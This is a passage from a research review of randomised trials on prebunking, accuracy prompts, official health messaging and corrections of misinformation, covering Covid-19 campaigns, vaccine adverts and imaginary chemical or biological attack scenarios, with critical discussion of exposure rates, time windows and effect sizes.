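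Roozenbeek and colleagues think the main reason was delivery. Twitter used "fuzzy matching" to protect privacy, so only about 30% of the people it targeted came from the researchers' lists. The rest were other users whom Twitter had matched to those lists. About 25% of targeted users were shown a video, so at most about 7.5% of the accounts in the analysis (25% of 30%) had seen their video, and the researchers could not tell which ones. Some people in the control group may have seen the prebunking video.

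The true figure may be lower. The 25% is based on impressions, the number of times an advert appears on a screen, and one person can account for several. In the second campaign, the prebunking video had 39,067 views for a list of 323,993 accounts, or 12%. Taking 30% of that gives an exposure of 3.6%.

### How low exposure hides an effect

A video's average effect across a group is smaller when few people see it, as with a leaflet that only a third of households read. Suppose the video changes some behaviour by 10 percentage points among viewers. The average change across the group is 0.75 points if 7.5% of the group saw it (0.075 × 10), and 0.36 points if 3.6% did.

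Researchers can estimate the effect on viewers by dividing the average effect by the share of people who saw the video, but this also enlarges the margin of error. When that share is 7.5%, the margin becomes about 13 times larger. If a trial finds an average effect of zero, plus or minus half a point, the effect on viewers could be anywhere from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 6.7 points. The Twitter result therefore provides almost no evidence on whether watching the video changes people's behaviour.

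A true effect of 10 points would also be optimistic. On YouTube, the emotional language video raised recognition by only two or three points, and sharing is harder to change than recognition. A more realistic guess is that viewers would share 6% fewer links to unreliable sites, which is close to the best results from other kinds of advert. With 7.5% exposure, unreliable links would fall from 470 to 468 per 100,000 tweets with links. Ordinary variation between two groups of users could easily hide a change that small.

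The trial is more informative about delivery. If an agency gives a platform a list of people to reach, most of them may never see its message, and the average effect on the list will then be small however good the video is. This matters less for a campaign aimed at the general public, because adverts that miss the people on the list still reach other members of the public. It would be a serious problem for a health agency trying to reach the followers of one account that was spreading a false claim about treatment.

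### Choosing the time window

Roozenbeek and colleagues also used their data to show how easily a trial like this can produce a false finding. One of their methods, difference-in-differences, calculates:

effect = (treated group after − treated group before) − (control group after − control group before)

Subtracting the control group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a big news story. But the researchers still have to decide how long the "before" and "after" periods should be.

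Over the whole study period, most of the emotions the researchers measured showed a statistically significant difference. They did not think the video caused this, because earlier research had found that even its effect on recognition faded within 48 hours. When they looked only at the 24 hours on each side of the launch, a different set of emotions showed differences, in no consistent direction. With one hour on each side, the effects almost disappeared.

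A second method used the control group to predict what the treated group would have done without the video. It found no effect over the full study. When the researchers cut the data off 72 hours after the launch, it showed small but significant increases in angry and sad retweets, the opposite of what difference-in-differences had shown. In another analysis, the researchers made 576 hour-by-hour comparisons, of which five or six should be significant at the 1% level by chance alone.

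Someone who chose the method and time window after seeing the results could therefore have reported that prebunking made Twitter users either calmer or angrier. The researchers recommend deciding in advance how long an effect should last and keeping to that window.

### Adverts that changed what people posted

Other trials have detected changes in posting after an advertising campaign, although their adverts were not prebunks. Lin and Pennycook (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, tested short reminders to consider whether posts are accurate. Researchers at Meta randomly assigned 33 million American Facebook users to see either an average of about three of these adverts over three weeks or ordinary adverts. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, an accuracy advert reduced the chance of sharing any in the next hour by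 2.6%. There was no detectable effect over the full three weeks. One version, a nine-second video warning that some stories use emotional language, was close to a very short prebunk, and its results did not differ significantly from the other versions' results.

A university team ran accuracy adverts on Twitter for at least eight days, at a rate of about three per person per day, but only 60% of the treatment group saw any. Among users who had recently shared low-quality content, the treatment group as a whole shared 3.7% less of it than the control group, which implies a reduction of about 6% among those who saw the adverts. Adjusting for people who saw no adverts works here because exposure was much higher than in the prebunking trial. The adverts had no significant effect on people who had not recently shared such content. This may also help explain the null result in the prebunking trial,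 which recruited followers of people who had posted misinformation. Many of those followers may have shared little of it themselves.

The one-hour result on Facebook calls for some caution. Roozenbeek and colleagues gave their warning because time windows vary between studies, and they cite this research as an example. The Twitter result does not depend on such a short window.

In Nigeria, *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) tested 42-second video adverts in which celebrities discouraged ethnic hatred, in a trial of 73,136 X users who had engaged with hateful posts. Over 20 weeks, 45.8% of the treatment group saw at least one advert, and those who did saw an average of about 50. Hateful posts fell by 2.5% across the treatment group, or an estimated 5.5% among those who saw an advert. About three-quarters of the reduction lasted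 for the next four months. This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than the Instagram poll, because the researchers assigned people at random and counted everyone's posts.

But people in the treatment group also posted 4.6% less of everything, so part of the fall in hateful posts may reflect less time on X. Roozenbeek and colleagues describe a similar result for the *Spot the Troll* quiz, which teaches people to recognise fake accounts. Twitter users who took it retweeted less of everything for a week, perhaps because they had become less sure what to trust. In an emergency, a general reluctance to share would slow official instructions as well as rumours. The accuracy adverts, however, had little effect on how many other posts people shared.

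### From recognition to behaviour

Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that a prebunking video can stop someone from sharing a false claim only if six conditions are met. The person must share such claims, and must do so by mistake rather than out of political loyalty or habit. They must be open to being taught and watch the video properly. They must then come across a false claim before the lesson fades, and it must be one they would otherwise have shared. If half of people met each condition, independently of the others, fewer than 2 in 100 would meet all six.

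Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested one of these steps in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. They note that the YouTube trial asked people directly which technique a headline used, which nobody does in ordinary life. They therefore showed the same video about emotional language to people scrolling through a simulated feed, and recorded what the participants liked and shared. Across four randomised experiments with 3,832 participants, the video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts designed to test emotional manipulation. The effect disappeared when the feed contained real tweets, or posts using other techniques.

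This conflicts with the simulated feed experiment by McPhedran and colleagues, in which inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation. The two teams used different lessons and posts, and either difference may explain the conflicting results. A simulated feed has fewer distractions than a real one, so Wang and colleagues expect the video to have even less effect on a live platform.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) estimates what prebunking might do to a whole network. It uses a computer model of how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, and changes the users' behaviour by amounts based on earlier prebunking experiments. In the simulation, retweeting fell modestly and the division of users into separate camps hardly changed. Switching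 everyone to a chronological feed reduced that division more. The simulation assumes that the experimental effects carry over to retweeting, which the live trials have not shown, so it suggests only that the benefits would be modest even if the effects did carry over.

### Who ran the trials

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped design the videos for the YouTube trial and funded the Instagram and Twitter trials. One of its researchers, Beth Goldberg, co-wrote the YouTube and Twitter papers. Jigsaw staff also helped plan the Instagram campaign, as did Reality Team, an American non-profit that employs three of the Instagram paper's five authors. Two Cambridge psychologists, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, co-wrote all three papers.

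Google owns YouTube and runs prebunking campaigns, so it has an interest in good results. The researchers did publish the disappointing Twitter trial and describe its problems in detail, which counts in their favour. Still, no independent team appears to have repeated any of the three trials on a live platform. Wang and colleagues came closest, but they used a simulated feed, and two of them, Lin and Pennycook, also work on accuracy prompts, a rival approach.

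### Cost and speed

Advertising is cheap if the aim is only to get a video onto people's screens, but prices are hard to compare because each platform counts views differently.

| Campaign | Cost per 1,000 impressions | Cost per viewer or view |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube prebunking | Not reported | $0.05 per view of at least 30 seconds |
| Instagram prebunking | $8.25 | About $0.16 per person who watched at least half |
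| Twitter prebunking, including control adverts | About $63 | About $0.11 per video view |

The Instagram adverts look much cheaper than the Twitter ones, but few people watched them for long. If the measured gains in recognition are accurate, adverts on both YouTube and Instagram cost roughly a dollar for each extra person who could name the technique. Nobody can yet calculate the cost of preventing one person from sharing a false claim, let alone from acting on it.

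Reaching people who already follow unreliable sources may cost more. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, used adverts on X to encourage followers of five accounts that spread health misinformation to follow either the CDC or a group of scientists who explain public health research. They spent $978.48 on 28,582 impressions, or about $34 per thousand. About 1% of impressions led to a click. The scientists gained three followers, and the CDC declined to share its figures. Delivery was still unreliable in February 2025, more than two years after the prebunking trial. When the researchers uploaded lists of 20,000 accounts, X typically found only 8,000 to 9,000, without explaining why.

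Adverts also take time to reach people, which limits their use once an emergency has begun. The YouTube campaign reached about 350,000 people a day, and the Instagram campaign took six days to reach its 45,285 viewers. Larger budgets would speed this up. Lin and Pennycook suggest running accuracy adverts when misinformation is likely to surge, such as during natural disasters. That could work during an outbreak lasting weeks, but not in the first minutes after a chemical release.

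## Trials of official and expert messages during real epidemics

During Covid-19, researchers ran very large randomised trials of health messages. Messages from a famous economist in West Bengal and from doctors and nurses in the United States both reduced travel, and recorded infections fell slightly in the American trial. This is the strongest evidence that messages can change behaviour in a real emergency, but neither campaign set out to refute a false claim. Researchers who tested corrections of false claims about a disease found weaker or shorter-lived effects, and they mostly measured beliefs rather than behaviour.

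The trials need to show whether a message changed what people did, whether it reduced belief in a particular falsehood, and whether people received it before or after they encountered the falsehood, but most show only one of these.

### Messages that changed behaviour

In early May 2020, with India in lockdown, the West Bengal government and the telecom company Reliance Jio sent text messages about the coronavirus to 28 million subscribers. *Can a Trusted Messenger Change Behavior when Information is Plentiful?*, by Banerjee, Alsan and colleagues, reports a trial of these messages. In 1,085 postal areas, the text announced an appeal by Abhijit Banerjee, who had recently won the Nobel prize in economics, and linked to a two-and-a-half-minute video of him speaking. In 129 control areas, an almost identical text left out his name and linked to a government website. The trial therefore compared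 a well-known expert with ordinary official information, which people already had plenty of. In a survey that year, people said they had heard about the importance of distancing some 20 times in the previous two days.

The videos included a request that anyone with a fever or cough contact their local community health worker. The researchers phoned 759 of these workers, who answered mainly from their records. In the first five days, fever reports were 81% higher in the areas that received the videos, and reports of respiratory symptoms were 90% higher. The message could hardly have changed the number of sick people that quickly, so the difference reflects more people reporting symptoms. The underlying numbers were small, with fever reports rising from about 0.28 to 0.51 per worker over three days. Fever reporting was still more than 40% higher in August.

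The researchers also surveyed 1,883 current and former village council members. In the control areas, 37% had left their village in the previous two days, and the share was 7.4 percentage points lower in the areas with the videos. Respondents in the areas with the videos also said that people in their village washed their hands more often on returning home. These answers could reflect what respondents thought they ought to say, but Facebook's location data also showed more active users in those areas for about a week, which suggests that people stayed at home more, used their phones more, or both.

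It is unclear how the messages did this, because only 1.1% of recipients opened the video. Even if all of them had cancelled a trip, travel among recipients would have fallen by only 1.1 percentage points, so most of the effect must have come from the text itself, from people passing the message on, or from chance. Banerjee and colleagues think the message spread from person to person, and respondents who were not Jio customers did report a larger rise in handwashing than customers. But conversations about Covid-19 seem to have become slightly rarer in the treated areas. Chance may also have inflated the result, since the reported *p*-value implies that the true fall in travel could be from about 1 to 14 points.

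The eight versions of the video stressed different precautions and different reasons for taking them, but their effects did not detectably differ. This may mean that the messenger mattered more than the wording, but the trial could not test this because the government insisted on using its most credible figure. Another randomised trial in India found that text messages encouraging precautions such as handwashing and distancing did not change behaviour.

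The American trial also measured infections. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, doctors and nurses recorded 20-second videos on their phones asking people to stay at home for the holidays, and Facebook showed them as adverts in 13 states. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, randomly divided 820 counties into two groups. The adverts ran in three-quarters of the zip codes in one group and a quarter of those in the other. The adverts reached about 12 million people at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas, and each person saw about three.

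| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled in the three days before the holiday | 1.0 percentage point lower | 0.4 to 1.6 lower |
| Share of people leaving home on the holiday | No detectable difference | 0.4 points lower to 0.4 higher |
| Recorded infections in the two weeks starting five days after the holiday | 3.5% lower | 0.7% to 6.2% lower |

The first two rows compare counties with many adverts to counties with few, so a comparison with places that had no adverts might have shown a larger difference. The infection figures compare zip codes with and without the adverts.

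The combination of results is plausible. About 72% of people in both groups left home on the holiday, but they may have visited neighbours instead of relatives in another state, which would carry the virus less far. The fall in infections is less certain than the fall in travel. Infections clearly fell at Christmas (by 4.2%), but the fall at Thanksgiving (2.7%) could have been due to chance. Recorded infections also depend on how many people get tested. The effect seemed to end within about two weeks, so a health agency would have to repeat such a campaign before each period of risk.

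The adverts reached 35% of Facebook users in the targeted areas at Thanksgiving and 66% at Christmas. This was a far larger share than the prebunking video reached in the Twitter trial, which made a small effect easier to detect. Targeting areas instead of individuals also allowed Breza and colleagues to use public health records, which do not show who saw an advert.

The campaign's effect did not differ significantly between Republican and Democratic counties. At Christmas, the researchers left out 60 rural counties with strong support for Donald Trump, after the Thanksgiving adverts drew some extremely hostile comments. The Thanksgiving results in those counties had not differed significantly from results elsewhere.

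### A message from a trusted organisation in Zimbabwe

The trial that came closest to combining behaviour with a false claim took place in Zimbabwe, soon after the government imposed its first Covid-19 lockdown. Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020), in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, worked with Kubatana, a civil society organisation that sends news to about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. Everyone received the same messages, but a randomly chosen half received each one on Monday and the rest on Saturday. A survey on Thursday compared the two groups, which gave the researchers a control group without permanently withholding health information from anyone.

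The first week's message explained how the virus spreads and why distancing matters, and the second week's debunked a widely circulated fake cure. Among the subscribers surveyed, 30% believed that drinking hot water would cure the virus, and 25% believed that inhaling steam would. People who had received the message answered about 7 percentage points more of the factual questions correctly, an improvement of 0.26 standard deviations.

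To find out whether people had broken the lockdown, the researchers used a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without saying so directly. Some respondents saw a list of four harmless activities and said how many, but not which, they had done in the past three days. Others saw the same list with a fifth activity, visiting friends or family outside the home. If the first group averages 2.00 activities and the second 2.37, the difference of 0.37 means that about 37% of people made such a visit.

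By this measure, 37% of people who had not yet received the message had visited someone, compared with 7% of those who had. A 30-point fall is unusually large for one WhatsApp message, and the true effect is probably smaller. List experiments are imprecise, and only 868 people answered over the two weeks, or 1% to 2% of subscribers each week. The *p*-value for the 7% figure implies a margin of error of about 19 points. If the 37% figure has a similar margin, the fall could be from about 3 to 57 points.

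The similar effect in both weeks is also odd, because the message about a fake cure, unlike the one about distancing, gave people no obvious reason to stay at home. Perhaps any message from Kubatana reminded people that the virus was serious, or perhaps the second week had too few responses (283) to tell the two effects apart.

Subscribers had chosen to receive news from a human rights group, so they were probably more willing to believe it than other Zimbabweans would be. Respondents told Bowles and colleagues that the sources of Covid-19 information they trusted most on WhatsApp were international organisations, followed closely by local non-governmental organisations. A government that people distrust may therefore do better to send its corrections through such groups. Sending messages too often could be a problem, however. Kubatana tripled the number of WhatsApp messages it sent during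 the study, and survey responses halved in the second week.

### Vaccine adverts and vaccination

Vaccine campaigns provide far more data, but most of it comes from surveys. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) combined 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram adverts for Covid-19 vaccines. The adverts came from 174 health organisations, cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. The analysis included nearly all the relevant experiments on the two platforms, which avoids the usual problem of researchers publishing successes more often than failures.

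On average, the adverts raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. The largest gain, 1.23 points, was in knowledge of how to get vaccinated. The adverts also slightly improved beliefs about vaccine safety and importance. They had no detectable average effect on willingness to be vaccinated, belief that the vaccines worked, or trust in the organisation behind the advert.

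Athey and colleagues estimate that it cost $3.41 to change one person's answer and $5.68 to produce one additional vaccination. They calculated the second figure without observing any vaccinations, by dividing $3.41 by 0.6, the correlation between favourable survey answers and vaccination rates across American counties. This assumes that changing people's answers with adverts also changes their behaviour at the rate suggested by differences between counties. But those differences may have other causes, such as how easy it is to reach a clinic. Since the adverts did not increase willingness on average, the true cost could be much higher.

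Trials that measured vaccination directly had mixed results. In Ukraine, UNICEF ran Facebook campaigns for ten weeks in half of the country's provinces and for five weeks in the other half. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* reports no effect on vaccination rates. *Randomised experimental evaluation of a social media campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccination* describes two experiments in Nigeria. One reduced vaccine hesitancy, and the other showed a rise in vaccination that was not statistically significant. Text reminders did better. Athey and colleagues note that in California, a message sent one day after people became eligible raised vaccination by 3.57 percentage points. A reminder helps people who already intend to act, so it does not have to persuade them first, as an advert usually does.

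Beliefs already shaped by rumours may be particularly hard to change with general promotion. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* examined five Covid-19 vaccination campaigns. The share of people who considered vaccination important was measured in four of them and rose in three, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Concern about side effects, a common subject of vaccine rumours, did not change significantly.

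### Corrections that failed or faded

The least encouraging results on corrections come from Brazil, where Carey, Chi and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of corrective information about disease epidemics and outbreaks*, tested corrections of false claims about yellow fever and Zika, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The Zika corrections did not reduce belief in the false claims. They also made people less likely to believe six of nine facts about the epidemic, according to Scientific American's *Attempts at Debunking “Fake News” about Epidemics Might Do More Harm*. The researchers suggest that people who learn that some of what they have heard is wrong may start to doubt the rest, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect.

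The harm to other beliefs appeared in both 2017 and 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Lessons Learned From Addressing Myths About Zika and Yellow Fever Outbreaks* (2020). Corrections about yellow fever worked better than those about Zika, perhaps because Brazilians were more familiar with yellow fever. If familiarity is the reason, corrections about a rare pathogen or toxic chemical would face the same difficulty as those about Zika, though two diseases are too few to establish this. Neither set of corrections increased people's support for mosquito control or their intention to protect themselves.

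Another group of experiments, run in the United States, Britain and Canada during Covid-19, had better immediate results. Participants read either four fact-checks or four unrelated articles. The fact-checks refuted claims that antibiotics or hydroxychloroquine could cure Covid-19, that China had created the virus as a bioweapon, and that a group funded by Bill Gates had patented it. They reduced the perceived accuracy of these claims by about 30% in the first American test, 45% in Britain, and 16% to 19% in Canada. The effects were often largest among people who were most misinformed or had little trust in health institutions.

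By the next survey, roughly one month later in the United States and two months later in Britain, people who had read the fact-checks believed the false claims about as much as those who had not. Repeating the same fact-checks did not strengthen the effect. The surveys did not measure behaviour, so they cannot show whether the temporary change in belief made anyone less likely to take a useless drug.

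Unlike the Zika corrections, these fact-checks hardly affected belief in true claims. The only significant drop, in one British survey, was very small. Hoes and colleagues, by contrast, found increased scepticism in the United States and Poland. Corrections therefore reduced belief in true claims in some experiments, but not in all of them.

The bioweapon fact-check also seems to have reduced belief in a separate claim, that the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and the government was hiding this. Most experts rejected that claim when the researchers designed the study, but later reports made it more plausible, and the question remains unresolved. After a suspected biological attack, officials may need to refute one story about the pathogen's origin before they know where it came from. Their correction could make people reject a related explanation that later turns out to be true,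 so they should say which questions are still open.

### Before the falsehood or after it

Most corrections in these studies came after the false claim had spread, so the studies are mainly evidence about debunking. They cannot show whether warning people beforehand would have worked better.

*Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* compared showing a correction before and after a false post. Of the 1,543 people in its main analysis, some saw a post suggesting that a hot bath could prevent Covid-19 and a World Health Organization graphic that refuted it. The graphic appeared either before or after the false post, and either the organisation or an ordinary user shared it. Neither the order nor the source made a detectable difference.

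In all these conditions, the graphic reduced the mistaken belief that a hot bath raises body temperature. It did not reduce the belief that a hot bath prevents infection, the one that could lead someone to skip real precautions. Participants who saw only the false post believed its claim no more than those who saw neither the post nor the graphic, so there was little effect for the graphic to counter. The order might have mattered with a more convincing false claim.

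In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, younger and older adults saw infographics refuting Covid-19 myths, such as the idea that garlic is a cure. Later in the same session, they saw either further accurate information or misinformation. The benefit of the infographics shrank if misinformation followed. Showing refutations before misinformation resembles fact-based prebunking, although these infographics came from a page meant to debunk myths already in circulation. If misinformation can weaken a correction within one session, health authorities should expect to repeat their corrections throughout an outbreak.

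A Nigerian experiment used the opposite order, first showing people fake news about the Covid-19 vaccine in a WhatsApp group, then giving half of them online counselling about why vaccination mattered. Those who received counselling were more willing to be vaccinated. *A scoping review of COVID-19 online mis/disinformation in Black communities* found only three studies of ways to address such misinformation, including this experiment and the Zimbabwean trial.

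| Study | Change in behaviour | Belief in a specific falsehood | Timing of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, West Bengal | More symptom reports, less travel | Not tested | No specific falsehood |
| Breza and colleagues, United States | Less travel, fewer recorded infections | Not tested | No specific falsehood |
| Bowles and colleagues, Zimbabwe | Fewer visits during lockdown, with a wide margin of error | Better knowledge, including about a fake cure | After |
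| Carey and colleagues, Brazil | No change in intentions; behaviour not measured | No improvement for Zika; better for yellow fever | After |
| Fact-checks in the United States, Britain and Canada | Not measured | Lower at first, but not at the next survey | After |
| *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* | No real-world behaviour observed | Lower for one of two beliefs | Before and after |
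| *One Dose Is Not Enough* | No real-world behaviour observed | Benefit shrank after misinformation | Before |

Only the last two studies in the table corrected a specific false claim before people saw it and then tested their beliefs, and only one of those compared this with a correction given afterwards. The European experiment on climate and vaccine articles also compared messages given before and after, but its prebunks did not refute a particular claim. All three were online experiments. None of the field trials in the table warned people about a specific falsehood before they saw it and then measured what they did.

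Even for corrections given afterwards, the link between belief and action is poorly understood. According to *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, most earlier research on Covid-19 corrections covered one country at a time, seldom examined how long the effects lasted, and left unclear whether correcting false beliefs makes people more willing to be vaccinated.

The method used in Zimbabwe could fill part of this gap. If a health agency expected a particular rumour, it could send everyone a refutation but randomly vary the date. Some people would then receive it before the rumour arrived and others afterwards, and the agency could compare what the two groups believed and did.

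### How authorities communicated in practice

Trials usually test a clear, carefully prepared message, but in a real emergency several authorities speak at once and their advice changes. *A Failure to Communicate?* (Sauer, Truelove and colleagues, 2021) compared American messaging during the first ten months of Covid-19 with the six principles in CDC's own manual. It found that leaders followed the principles unevenly and that CDC itself sometimes fell short.

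The advice on masks shows how officials can damage their credibility without meaning to deceive anyone. On 29 February 2020, the US Surgeon General said that masks were not effective in protecting the general public, although studies of whether they reduced transmission were still under way. Little more than a month later, CDC advised people to wear cloth masks, partly because evidence had grown that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Changing the advice was reasonable, but the Surgeon General had presented an open question as settled. Admitting the uncertainty, as the manual advises, would have made the change easier to explain.

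In other cases, leaders knew more than they said or did not follow their own advice. President Trump later acknowledged playing down the threat, saying he had wanted to avoid panic. In July, CDC issued guidance on reopening schools. Trump called the guidance "very tough and expensive", and two weeks later CDC issued a less strict version, which looked to many people like a response to political pressure. California's governor attended a large party shortly after telling residents to avoid large gatherings, and Denver's mayor flew across the country for Thanksgiving after urging others not to travel.

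Sauer and colleagues also give examples of better practice. Maryland's governor and Baltimore's mayor held weekly press conferences with simple instructions on what to do. The researchers, who work at Johns Hopkins University, praise the university's Covid-19 dashboard, which became a trusted source partly because it appeared early. They chose examples that had received national media attention and did not measure how any of them affected behaviour. Their account shows how far leaders departed from the guidance, but not how many more people would have worn masks or stayed at home if leaders had followed it.

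Some measurements are available from a much smaller outbreak in Italy, though without a control group. In early 2019, health officials traced a tuberculosis outbreak in a primary school to one of the teachers. Tests found 13 active cases and 50 latent infections. Some members of the public demanded that the authorities close the school, vaccinate everyone, or exclude any child with a positive skin test. Drawing on CDC's manual, the local health authority held two public meetings, opened a telephone hotline and an information desk in the school, and issued weekly press announcements.

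Gentili, Bardin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Communication Measures Implemented During a School Tuberculosis Outbreak*, surveyed parents whose children had initially tested negative. Of the 760 who replied, 32.4% said they had thought the risk was high when they first heard about the outbreak, but only 11.3% still thought so after the authority's communication efforts. All 493 people due for a second test attended. Communication may have helped, but parents also had other reasons to feel safer, since their children had tested negative and the people with active tuberculosis were no longer at the school. Parents were also recalling their initial fears several weeks later.

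About 23% of parents said the meetings had not made the situation clear, and most of this group complained of conflicting explanations. At the first meeting, health staff stressed that children with tuberculosis are not very infectious. The number of known cases then rose as testing continued, and the researchers think this made the earlier reassurance look misleading.

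## Experiments with chemical and biological attack scenarios

In an Israeli experiment with imaginary attacks, official advice made people less inclined to go to hospital, even when they had also read a rumour urging them to go. In other experiments, volunteers followed decontamination instructions more often when the instructions were detailed, and people did not feel more at risk after receiving advance advice about terrorist attacks. All the emergencies were imaginary, and most of the studies measured what people said they would do. None of the experiments tested prebunking, because none warned people about a false claim and then showed it to them.

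### A rumour and official advice after an imaginary attack

*The Effect of Risk Communication on Public Behavior to Non-Conventional Terrorism* (Bodas, Ragoler and colleagues, 2021) reports an online trial with 1,802 adults in Israel. In May 2020, each participant read a scenario about an attack on a train at Tel Aviv's central station during the afternoon rush. The scenario, assigned at random, involved chlorine gas, anthrax powder or a radioactive "dirty bomb".

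Some participants read the report on a news site and others on social media. Half of the news-site readers also received official advice. One group of social media readers saw only the report, a second also saw a rumour, and a third saw the report with both the rumour and the official advice. The rumour, a post that seemed to come from an ordinary person, exaggerated the danger, told people to distrust the authorities and urged them to seek medical attention as soon as possible.

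Participants then rated how likely they were to go to a hospital if the report were true, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). About 45% chose "high" or "very high". Bodas and colleagues treat this figure as the starting point for planning, but it includes the 40% of participants who had received official advice. The share was presumably higher among those who had received none.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Chemical | Biological | Radiological |
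|---|---|---|---|
| News site, report only | 3.48 | 3.21 | 3.35 |
| News site, with advice | 2.88 | 2.89 | 2.91 |
| Social media, report only | 3.48 | 3.59 | 3.36 |
| Social media, with rumour | 3.54 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| Social media, with rumour and advice | 2.92 | 3.17 | 2.88 |

Advice lowered the average rating by 0.3 to 0.6 points, whether or not people had seen the rumour. Bodas and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.62), meaning that people who received advice had about half the odds of giving a higher rating at any point on the scale. Odds are the share of people who give an answer divided by the share who do not, so half the odds does not mean that half as many people would go to hospital. The odds ratio was 0.36 for the chemical attack and 0.49 for the biological one. It was 0.63 for the radiological attack, but that result could have been due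 to chance.

The odds ratios are harder to interpret than the averages. They are based on 1,081 people, the same number as in the social media groups, so they probably leave out everyone who read the news site. The calculation also adjusts for how worried people were after reading the material. If the advice worked partly by calming people, this adjustment would hide some of its effect.

Trust in the authorities fell slightly during the study, from 3.49 to 3.40 on a five-point scale, including among people who received the advice. Everyone had read about an attack, so the trial cannot show whether the news caused the fall. Participants who trusted the authorities more were slightly more likely, not less, to say they would go to a hospital, perhaps because they trusted hospitals too.

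After reading about the chemical attack, 36% of the trial's participants said they would stay indoors and close the windows, and 12% said they would go somewhere far away. When they imagined the attack in their home town, these figures rose to 48% and 24%. A false evacuation order would therefore reach many people already thinking of leaving.

### Why the rumour was a weak test

The rumour alone made no detectable difference to people's intention to go to hospital (odds ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.72 to 1.22), though a modest effect in either direction is possible. Bodas and colleagues suggest that participants may have disbelieved the post because it came from a stranger and used exaggerated language.

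Many people may also have already intended to do what the rumour advised. Going to hospital is an obvious response to a poison attack, and the news report alone produced ratings of about 3.2 to 3.6. A rumour might have more effect if it encouraged something people would not otherwise do, such as leaving a building where they were safe.

Modern disinformation can be much more convincing than this post. A false message could copy the health ministry's name and calm style, or reach people through a relative who believed it. Bodas and colleagues acknowledge that a post from a friend or family member might have had a different effect, and cite research on radiological disasters in which people said they would wait to see what their neighbours did. Participants saw a single post once, so the trial did not test the volume of messages or the two-way conversation that AI makes possible.

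The official advice, by contrast, was tested under ideal conditions. Everyone assigned to it saw it at once, and no fake version competed with it. Participants answered questions immediately afterwards, so some may have repeated what they had just read. The trial is good evidence that simple advice can outweigh a crude rumour when people see both. In a real attack, many people might see only the rumour, or two official-looking messages that contradict each other.

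It is also unclear whether the rumour weakened the advice, because no social media group received the advice without the rumour. The closest comparison group, news-site readers who received advice, had almost the same ratings as the rumour-and-advice group for the chemical and radiological attacks, but lower ratings for the biological attack (2.89 versus 3.17).

In the biological scenario, people who saw both the rumour and the advice gave lower ratings than people who saw only the report, but not significantly lower ratings than people who saw only the rumour. Bodas and colleagues suggest that participants may have been less willing to accept official advice about an imaginary biological emergency because the trial took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when many Israelis were unhappy with how the government was handling a real one.

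Chance is another plausible explanation. Each group had only about 120 people, and the group that saw only the rumour happened to give slightly lower ratings than the group that saw only the report, which made the measured effect of the advice smaller. The odds ratio was statistically significant for the biological attack but not for the radiological attack, the opposite of what the comparison of averages had suggested. The advice probably had a real but imprecisely measured effect in both scenarios.

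The advice appeared alongside the rumour, so the trial tested crisis risk communication. To test prebunking, the researchers would have had to warn one group beforehand to expect posts telling everyone to go to hospital.

### Decontamination with three styles of communication

Carter, Drury and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Responder Communication Improves Efficiency and Psychological Outcomes*, measured behaviour directly by putting 111 students through real decontamination showers in a car park at the University of Sussex. The students imagined that someone had released a chemical in a lecture theatre. They waited 20 minutes, undressed to swimwear and went through a fire service shower tent in groups of up to ten. Firefighters in protective suits ran the process, using a different style of communication in each of three sessions.

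| Style | What the volunteers heard | Average time | Gap between fastest and slowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Why decontamination protects health, regular updates and detailed instructions | 10 min 48 s | 1 min 30 s |
| Standard | Detailed instructions and two updates, with no health explanation | 14 min 50 s | 6 min 30 s |
| Brief | Basic instructions and two updates, with no health explanation | 11 min 50 s | 11 min 18 s |

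The ideal time was 9 minutes 30 seconds. A slower group holds up everyone behind it, while a faster one may not have washed properly. The full style came closest to the ideal and gave the most consistent results. One group in the brief session finished in 8 minutes 30 seconds, and another took almost 20 minutes.

Observers watching the video recordings counted significantly more disobedience and confusion in the brief session than in either of the others. Detailed practical instructions therefore seem to have had the most effect on whether people did as the firefighters asked. The health explanation may have helped too, but the experiment could not clearly isolate its effect. The firefighters were unsure how much they could say in the standard session and said less than the researchers intended. Volunteers rated the communication in that session no better than in the brief one.

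The order of the sessions is another weakness. The brief session came first and the full session last, so the firefighters had more practice by the time they used the full style. Practice alone would not explain why the middle session was the slowest, but only about 13 groups went through the showers, too few for the differences in timing to be conclusive. The researchers also did not assign students to sessions at random. The students chose their own time slots, though without knowing which style each would use.

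The volunteers had also agreed in advance to shower, and they knew that no chemical was involved. In a real incident people would have to undress completely, and Carter and colleagues expect fewer would comply.

### Why legitimacy can lead to cooperation

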